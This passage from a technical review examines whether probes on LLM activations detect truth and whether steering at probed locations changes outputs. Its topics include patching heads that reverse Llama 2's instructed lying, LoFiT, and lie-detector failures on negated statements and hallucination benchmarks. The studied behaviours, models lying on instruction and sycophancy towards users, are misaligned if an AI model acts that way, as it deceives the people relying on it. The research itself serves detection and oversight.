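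Because 19 of the 24 single heads fell short of the benchmark, the experiment doesn't show that all heads are interchangeable. An edit at a head with a poor probe score could also depend on a signal from a better-scoring head in the same layer. Wang and Veitch restrict $b^h$ to the chosen heads, but they describe no such restriction on $r$, which can draw on all 32 heads in the layer.

Heads chosen by probes also kept a small lead on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest these heads may affect what the model "knows" without having special control over what it writes, but they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence either.

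### Where an instruction to lie takes effect

Campbell and colleagues used patching, which inserts vectors taken from the model itself and so leaves much less freedom than a trained edit. They kept only statements easy enough for Llama 2 7B chat to judge confidently. Llama 2 70B chat was right more than 95% of the time with the best honest prompts, and often less than 5% of the time with the best lying prompts. A score that far below 50% suggests the model works out the right answer and then reverses it.

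Their probes support this explanation. In the early and middle layers, many head probes trained under an honest prompt also worked under a lying prompt, with up to about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23 of 80, many probes had accuracy as low as 10%, so they still picked up the signal but with its sign reversed.

To find where the reversal happens, Campbell and colleagues ran the same statement under both prompts. They saved the head outputs from the honest run and inserted them into the lying run at the last 25 tokens, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then patched all but one of the 320 heads in those layers, leaving out each head in turn. On 50 statements about science, leaving out any one of 46 heads lowered accuracy.

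Patching only those 46 heads, 0.9% of the model's total, worked better than patching all 320. Accuracy on the full set of science statements was 83% with the 46 heads patched and 64% with all 320 patched. The table shows percentage accuracy for the lying prompt used to choose the heads and for a different lying prompt, each next to a matching honest prompt.

| Topic | First prompt: lying | Lying, patched | Honest | Second prompt: lying | Lying, patched | Honest |
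|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 4.4 | 83.0 | 96.2 | 2.5 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Cities | 4.5 | 68.8 | 83.9 | 2.7 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Companies | 3.1 | 72.1 | 98.4 | 0.8 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Animals | 5.1 | 63.5 | 89.9 | 5.8 | 94.2 | 97.8 |
| Inventions | 19.7 | 40.2 | 81.1 | 7.9 | 89.0 | 93.7 |
| Chemical elements | 15.1 | 46.0 | 64.8 | 19.4 | 91.4 | 89.2 |

The heads also work well on topics and a prompt that weren't used to choose them. But both runs use the same statement, with the same truth value, and differ only in their instructions, so the patch most likely transfers the effect of being told to be honest. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the reversed signal could represent truth, intent or the answer the model is about to give.

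They also erased linear information about truth from five layers at a time. Accuracy changed most when they erased it from layers 19 to 23 or 25 to 29, and hardly at all for most other groups of layers. This is more direct evidence that the model uses a truth signal in those layers.

The best token for a probe can be a poor place to intervene. Campbell and colleagues' probes read the last token, but patching the 46 heads at that token alone raised accuracy on science statements from 4.4% to just 8.8%. Patching them at the last five tokens raised it to 35.2%, and at the last 15 to 70.4%.

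Wang and Veitch's retest weakens the argument that, because editing the heads with the best probe scores works, truth must be located in those heads. The probe scores still show that truth is easy to read there. Most of Campbell and colleagues' case also stands, because they chose heads by their effect on the answers, and patching other groups of layers in the same way had much less effect.

Campbell and colleagues do not report testing 46 random heads from the same five layers. Leaving out one head at a time can also miss heads that duplicate each other. Their results show that these 46 heads are often enough to make the model answer honestly, but other sets might work too.

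### Choosing heads by training

In *LOFIT*, Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) choose attention heads by learning which ones are useful to change. They multiply each number in every head's output by a trainable factor that starts close to one, and train these factors on the task with a penalty that keeps most of them near their starting value. They then select the 3% of heads whose factors change most, discard the factors, and train a fixed vector for each selected head to add to its output.

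They also trained such vectors at heads chosen by probes and at random heads. The table gives MC1 scores on TruthfulQA, in per cent. The Inference-Time Intervention column gives the scores for probe-chosen heads without trained vectors.

| Model | Unedited | Inference-Time Intervention | Trained vectors: random heads | Trained vectors: probe-chosen heads | Trained vectors: LoFiT heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
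| Gemma 7B | 31.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.1 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

Choosing heads with LoFiT scores 3.8 points higher than choosing them with probes in Gemma, but only 1.0 and 0.2 points higher in the Llama models. With about 800 questions, one point is about eight answers. Training the vectors matters far more than how the heads are chosen, since even random heads with trained vectors beat Inference-Time Intervention by 13 to 26 points.

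The choice of heads makes some difference. Probe-chosen heads beat random ones in all three models, by up to 10.5 points in Llama 2 7B. When Yin and colleagues trained for TruthfulQA at heads that LoFiT had selected for two reasoning tasks, scores were 5 to 12 points lower than with the heads it had selected for TruthfulQA. These results are compatible with the retest, because MC1 is a multiple-choice score and Wang and Veitch also saw a small lead for probe-chosen heads on multiple choice. *REAL* (2025) reports that another way of ranking heads improves both LoFiT and Inference-Time Intervention on TruthfulQA.

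### The best direction to read and the best direction to push

Even at a good location, the most accurate probe may point in a poor direction for steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on the residual stream with a range of directions:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how texts with the same label vary, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With a small $\lambda$, the formula gives less weight to directions in which such texts vary a lot. With a very large $\lambda$, it gives the ordinary mean difference.

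In recent Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, probes for truthfulness and sentiment worked best with a fairly small $\lambda$, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models along both directions on TruthfulQA, at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. But steering along the best probe's direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference.

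The earlier example, in which the first number is signal plus noise and the second is the same noise alone, shows why. The best probe there has the direction (1, −1). But if the model uses only the first number, a push of length one in that direction raises that number by only 0.71, because the push also changes the second number. A push of the same length along the mean difference, (1, 0), raises the first number by 1.

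### Neurons that predict medical errors

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, looked for feed-forward neurons that predict when a model will answer a medical question incorrectly, then changed those neurons to try to reduce errors. A neuron here is one number in the feed-forward layer's wide inner vector. They used about 21,000 questions and read the neurons at the last token of the prompt. The table gives AUROCs at each model's best layer.

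| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 |

Randomly chosen neurons did almost as well as selected ones, so the signal must be spread widely across the layer. The selected neurons had a clear advantage only when the probe used fewer than about 50 neurons.

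The scores combine four question sets with very different error rates, so a probe can do well partly by recognising the type of question. PMC-LLaMA, for example, got 75% of the questions wrong in one set and 7% in another. Within the two sets of exam questions, its detection AUROC was only 0.60 and 0.59, compared with 0.86 and 0.79 for Llama.

Changing the neurons had very little effect. On Vankadaru and colleagues' measure of how far the output moved, changing the selected neurons scored 0.012 and changing random neurons scored 0.008. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 0.010. Stronger interventions didn't reliably change how often answers were correct, and targeted steering had no significant advantage over the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Some of these tests could easily have missed a real effect because they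 included fewer than 50 wrong answers. The interventions also changed only one layer.

A probe at the end of a question may detect that the model is likely to fail, perhaps because the question is hard. If the model never learned which drug treats a disease, changing the neurons that reflect this difficulty can't supply the drug's name. But missing knowledge can't fully explain why steering can fail even when a probe is accurate. In Genadi and colleagues' sycophancy experiments, the models had first answered correctly, yet steering with accurate feed-forward probes sometimes did worse than no steering.

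### Detecting falsehood and changing the output

A falsehood detector can use a signal that the model doesn't use. The best layer, token and kind of vector to read are those that score highest on new texts, and a random subset of neurons may do nearly as well as a selected one. But an unused signal may stay the same while the model's behaviour changes. The retest showed that edits at many heads can alter what a model writes, so a detector that reads only a few heads could miss such a change. Developers should therefore test a detector again whenever they fine-tune or edit the model.

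Probe accuracy is at best a way to find candidate locations for edits that change the output. The final choice should depend on how much each edit improves answers to held-out questions, and random locations should get the same tuning as the chosen ones. The mean difference is a better starting direction than the most accurate probe's direction, and a trained vector may do much better than either.

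Making a model decline to answer also seems easier than making it answer correctly. When Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards "I don't know" on general-knowledge questions, the models declined 18 to 44 percentage points more often where they had been wrong and inconsistent across repeated attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had kept giving the same wrong answer. Even on questions the models sometimes got right, steering corrected few answers, about as few as steering in a random direction.

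A probe can still help to decide when to steer. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering the model only on questions that a probe had flagged with steering it on every question, at a strength that lost as many correct answers. With steering only on flagged questions, the share of inconsistent wrong answers that the model declined to give rose by 29 points rather than 25 in Llama, 25 rather than 12 in Qwen, and 17 rather than 15 in Gemma.

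## Is it truth that the probes read, and does the signal hold on other data?

Researchers train a probe to reproduce labels. If another property closely matches the labels in the training data, a probe that reads that property will score as well as one that reads truth. The property might be a turn of phrase, how likely the text is, or a quirk of how the benchmark was built. To tell the two apart, researchers test the probe on data where the other property is no longer correlated with truth.

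### Negated statements

In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) ran such a test on SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads the vector at a statement's last token. Azaria and Mitchell, who proposed SAPLMA the same year, had trained it on five topics, such as cities and animals, and tested it on a sixth. It did well, which suggested that it detected truth in general.

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method for LLaMA 30B at three late layers and also got good results on held-out topics. Then they negated statements from two topics, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Five of the six probes (three layers for each topic) did worse than chance. The probes still did poorly when their training data included the plain versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies.

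They also argue more generally that a probe's training data can contain only statements that researchers can label with confidence. On such statements, a probe for truth would give nearly the same results as a probe for "true and commonly believed" or one for "true or asserted in textbooks". More data can rule out some of these alternatives, but ruling out the rest often requires statements that nobody can label reliably. I think this is right, though a probe for "true and commonly believed" would still catch many ordinary errors.

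Scores below chance suggest that the probes read something that negation reverses, as Marks and Tegmark suspected of early layers. Suppose a statement's vector is

$$x = \mu + \tau g + \tau p s$$

where $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $g$ is a truth signal that works for both forms, and $s$ is a signal that changes sign under negation. A mean-difference probe trained on plain statements has the direction $g + s$. Measured from $\mu$, its score for a true negated statement is

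$$(g+s)\cdot(g-s) = \lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert s\rVert^2$$

The probe therefore gets negated statements right if $g$ is longer than $s$, and backwards if $s$ is longer.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layer 7, the reversing signal explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, and the general signal about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general signal explained more than the reversing one. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. Its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, and it became reliable on them only in the middle layers.

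In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that whether probes transferred depended strongly on the model. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts, for six topics. The probes transferred on no topics in Llama 2 7B, four in each of Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. These counts are lenient because any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, counted as transfer. The kind of probe made little difference in the stronger models.

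Layer choice may explain some of this pattern. Bao and colleagues probed Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12 and its instruction-tuned version at layer 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals equally strong. Probes a few layers later might have transferred on more topics. The failures Levinstein and Herrmann found are harder to explain this way, since they used only the last eight layers of an older model.

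### Logical combinations and question answering

Bao and colleagues also tested whether a probe could create a truth signal that the model lacks. They gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained the same four probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the signal must come from the model's training. But a trained model also represents wording and plausibility, so this control can't show that the probes detect truth.

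In the trained model, probes fitted to single statements scored above 0.5 on every topic when tested on two statements joined by "and" or "or". They scored higher with "and" than with "or" on three topics. The probes also transferred to multiple-choice and general-knowledge questions. False worked examples in the prompt barely changed the multiple-choice results.

Transfer at this level can still leave many errors undetected. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 model answers to each general-knowledge question, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. It therefore accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

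### Benchmarks that give away the answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that the way researchers build benchmarks explains much of the apparent progress in detecting hallucinations. They tested 22 methods on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and a few on eleven other models. In four datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the input already contains the answers. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, the model answers in free text, and human experts or an automatic judge label the answer afterwards.

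Their control uses only the wording of the answers, measuring how similar the hallucinated answer is to the reference answer and giving rare words more weight. The table gives AUROCs for the control and a selection of methods. DRIFT, their own method, is a linear probe on how the residual stream changes between four upper layers, averaged over the answer's tokens. Their version of SAPLMA is a linear probe on the last token at one layer.

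| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only control | 0.98 | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| HaMI (probe using several sampled answers) | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Mean difference between paired answers | 1.00 | 0.87 | not applicable | not applicable |
| MIND (trained without truth labels) | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
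| SelfCheckGPT (agreement among ten answers) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The clearest evidence of an artefact is that DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Hussain and Kantarcioglu repeated the test with answers that the model wrote freely. They also dismiss the mean-difference method's perfect score, which the text-only control nearly matches. Most methods that need no truth labels performed poorly even where the input revealed the answer.

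SAPLMA and DRIFT held up best. On HaluBench, each averaged about 0.88 over the twelve models, but this dataset also contains textual clues. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the wording control as at chance there, while their table gives it 0.77. The two methods' lead over the control is about 0.14. On TruthfulQA, the lead is only 0.06 for SAPLMA and 0.04 for DRIFT, and DRIFT's is below their threshold of 0.05.

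Nearly every method failed on RAGTruth. The paper states that all scores fell between 0.43 and 0.57, but its table also contains a 0.39 and a 0.78. The 0.78 came from a probe that uses how much the activations vary across ten sampled answers, so I would not rule out internal signals on this dataset.

The control's formula compares the two answers with each other, so it gives one number per pair and leaves unclear how each answer is scored. If the control compares each answer with the reference, it uses information that a probe never receives. A high control score then shows that the wording differs, but not that a particular probe relies on the difference.

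DRIFT also transferred badly between datasets. When it was trained on one dataset and tested on another, only two of the 30 pairings gave an AUROC above 0.6. The best, trained on HaluEval and tested on HaluBench, reached 0.725, and several were far below 0.5.

### More realistic falsehoods

Another weakness of Azaria and Mitchell's statements is that many of the false ones are absurd. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." A probe could classify such a sentence as false just because it is improbable.

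They first reproduced the original results. In Llama 2 7B, SAPLMA's average accuracy on unseen topics was 82.8% at layer 16 and 73.3% at the last layer. They then repeated a harder test from the original study, on 245 sentences written by another model, OPT 6.7B. The AUROC was 0.68 at layer 16 and 0.77 at the last layer. OPT's best layer on the simple statements had been 20, so the best layer for one kind of text may not be the best for another.

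The probe's scores also shifted on the generated sentences, which explains part of the apparent loss of signal. Accuracy at the last layer was 64% with the usual cut-off of 0.5, but 73% with cut-offs chosen on separate validation data (0.89 on average).

To make falsehoods more plausible, Servedio and colleagues put every alternative value into a statement's template and favoured false versions with low perplexity, meaning those to which the model assigned high probability. They also discarded a fact if its true version was not among the most likely, on the grounds that the model probably hadn't learned it. This makes it harder for a probe to use likelihood as a shortcut for truth but may not prevent it, because the true versions must also be likely.

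Servedio and colleagues' second method turns the model's own answers to questions into true and false examples. They report that their results partly confirm the earlier findings, but that probes still have difficulty generalising to model-generated text.

### One notion of truth or several?

Poulis and colleagues looked for where transfer breaks down as statements become harder to check. Their factual tasks range from single statements about cities to counting how many cities in a list belong to a country. Their arithmetic tasks have one, two or three operations. Probes for simple facts worked from the early layers, while probes for arithmetic and for counting in longer lists needed later ones.

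At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts, even though the two kinds of text share almost no wording. But a probe trained on counting with two cities scored only 0.57 with five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82. Even probes trained and tested on the same task got worse when the list grew from two cities to three. Two cities may be easy because the model can check each one without counting.

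Poulis and colleagues did not measure whether the models themselves could judge these statements correctly. If a model can't count the cities, its vectors may contain no truth signal for a probe to detect. The harder statements were also longer, which could affect the vectors.

The probe directions for simple facts also changed when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct and ended with "Answer:". They were nearly at right angles to the directions found without this instruction, and probes trained without it lost accuracy at some layers when tested with it. But the instruction improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts, raising the one-step probe's score from 0.96 to 1.0. Neutral or random text of the same length also changed the directions, though less, and did not improve transfer in the same way.

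*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty, using definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a probe trained on any one of these transferred well to the others. For example, one trained on definitions scored 0.99 on facts about the world.

The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. The first is sycophancy towards a user who claims expertise. In the second, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counts as the lie because the user expects a false one. On this second test, a probe that detected only literal truth would score near 0 and one that detected honesty in this sense would score near 1, so a score of about 0.55 fits neither.

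A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside specific ones, and that training on a single domain may miss the general ones. Liu and colleagues had also improved transfer by training on 41 datasets. However, a probe can do well on several domains even if they share no signal. Suppose true and false texts produce the activations (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in one domain, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) in another. A probe trained on either domain is useless on the other, but the direction (1, 1) classifies both perfectly.

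Ying and colleagues raise a similar possibility, partly because steering Llama 3.1 8B along their general direction made its answers slightly worse, while steering along most specific directions made them slightly better. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that worked in one domain but were close to chance in others. So the fact that a single probe can cover many kinds of truth is weak evidence that the model has a single notion of truth.

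They also show that the angle between two probes is a poor test of whether the probes agree. Their alternative takes into account how the vectors vary in the test data, described by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test texts explained 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Two probes can be almost at right angles and still rank texts in nearly the same order if they differ mainly in directions along which the texts hardly vary. The near-right angles that Poulis and colleagues found between prompts are therefore weaker evidence of separate signals than their transfer results are.

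Further training of the model can also change how well probes transfer to other data. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all except ethics) scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions.

### Different vectors, different shortcuts

DRIFT scored 0.96 on HaluEval and SAPLMA scored 0.54, though both read the same model. A version of DRIFT that averages over tokens but leaves out the changes between layers still scored 0.95. The average over the answer's tokens probably contains clues about wording that the last token lacks.

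Kinds of vector could differ in a similar way. Head outputs, which draw on other tokens, might contain clues that the last token's query or value lacks. Ho and colleagues' head norms lost their advantage on TruthfulQA when the final full stop was left out. If true answers in a benchmark tend to end with a particular phrase, the kind of vector that best reflects the phrase could score highest there but not on answers without the phrase.

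This section's tests of negation, logical combinations, question answering, realistic falsehoods and kinds of truth all used the residual stream, as did SAPLMA and DRIFT. The results therefore can't show whether probes on queries, keys, values, head outputs or feed-forward outputs would transfer better or worse.

### A fair comparison

An experiment that could settle the ranking would have these steps:

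1. Collect true statements and plausible false ones, each in a plain and a negated form, along with answers that the model wrote itself. Keep all versions of a fact or question in the same split.
2. Run the model once on each text and save every kind of vector at the same tokens, such as the full stop and the last token of the exact answer.
3. Train the same kind of probe on every location, with the same labels and the same search over settings. Train a text-only classifier on the same labels as a control.
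4. Choose the best layer, head and token for each kind of vector on validation data, then score that choice once on new texts.
5. Without retraining, test the chosen probes on negated statements, harder tasks, different instructions and the model's own answers.

The test set would have to be large, because some kinds of vector differ by only about 0.02 in AUROC. At an AUROC of 0.90, about 2,000 true and 2,000 false texts give a standard error of 0.005, assuming the texts are independent. Researchers should report the best single location, the share of good locations and a combined score for each kind of vector.

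If probes on head outputs did best on plain statements but not on negated ones, their lead would probably come from wording or association. If they kept that lead on most of the new tasks and in several model families, that would be good evidence that truth is easier to read from head outputs.
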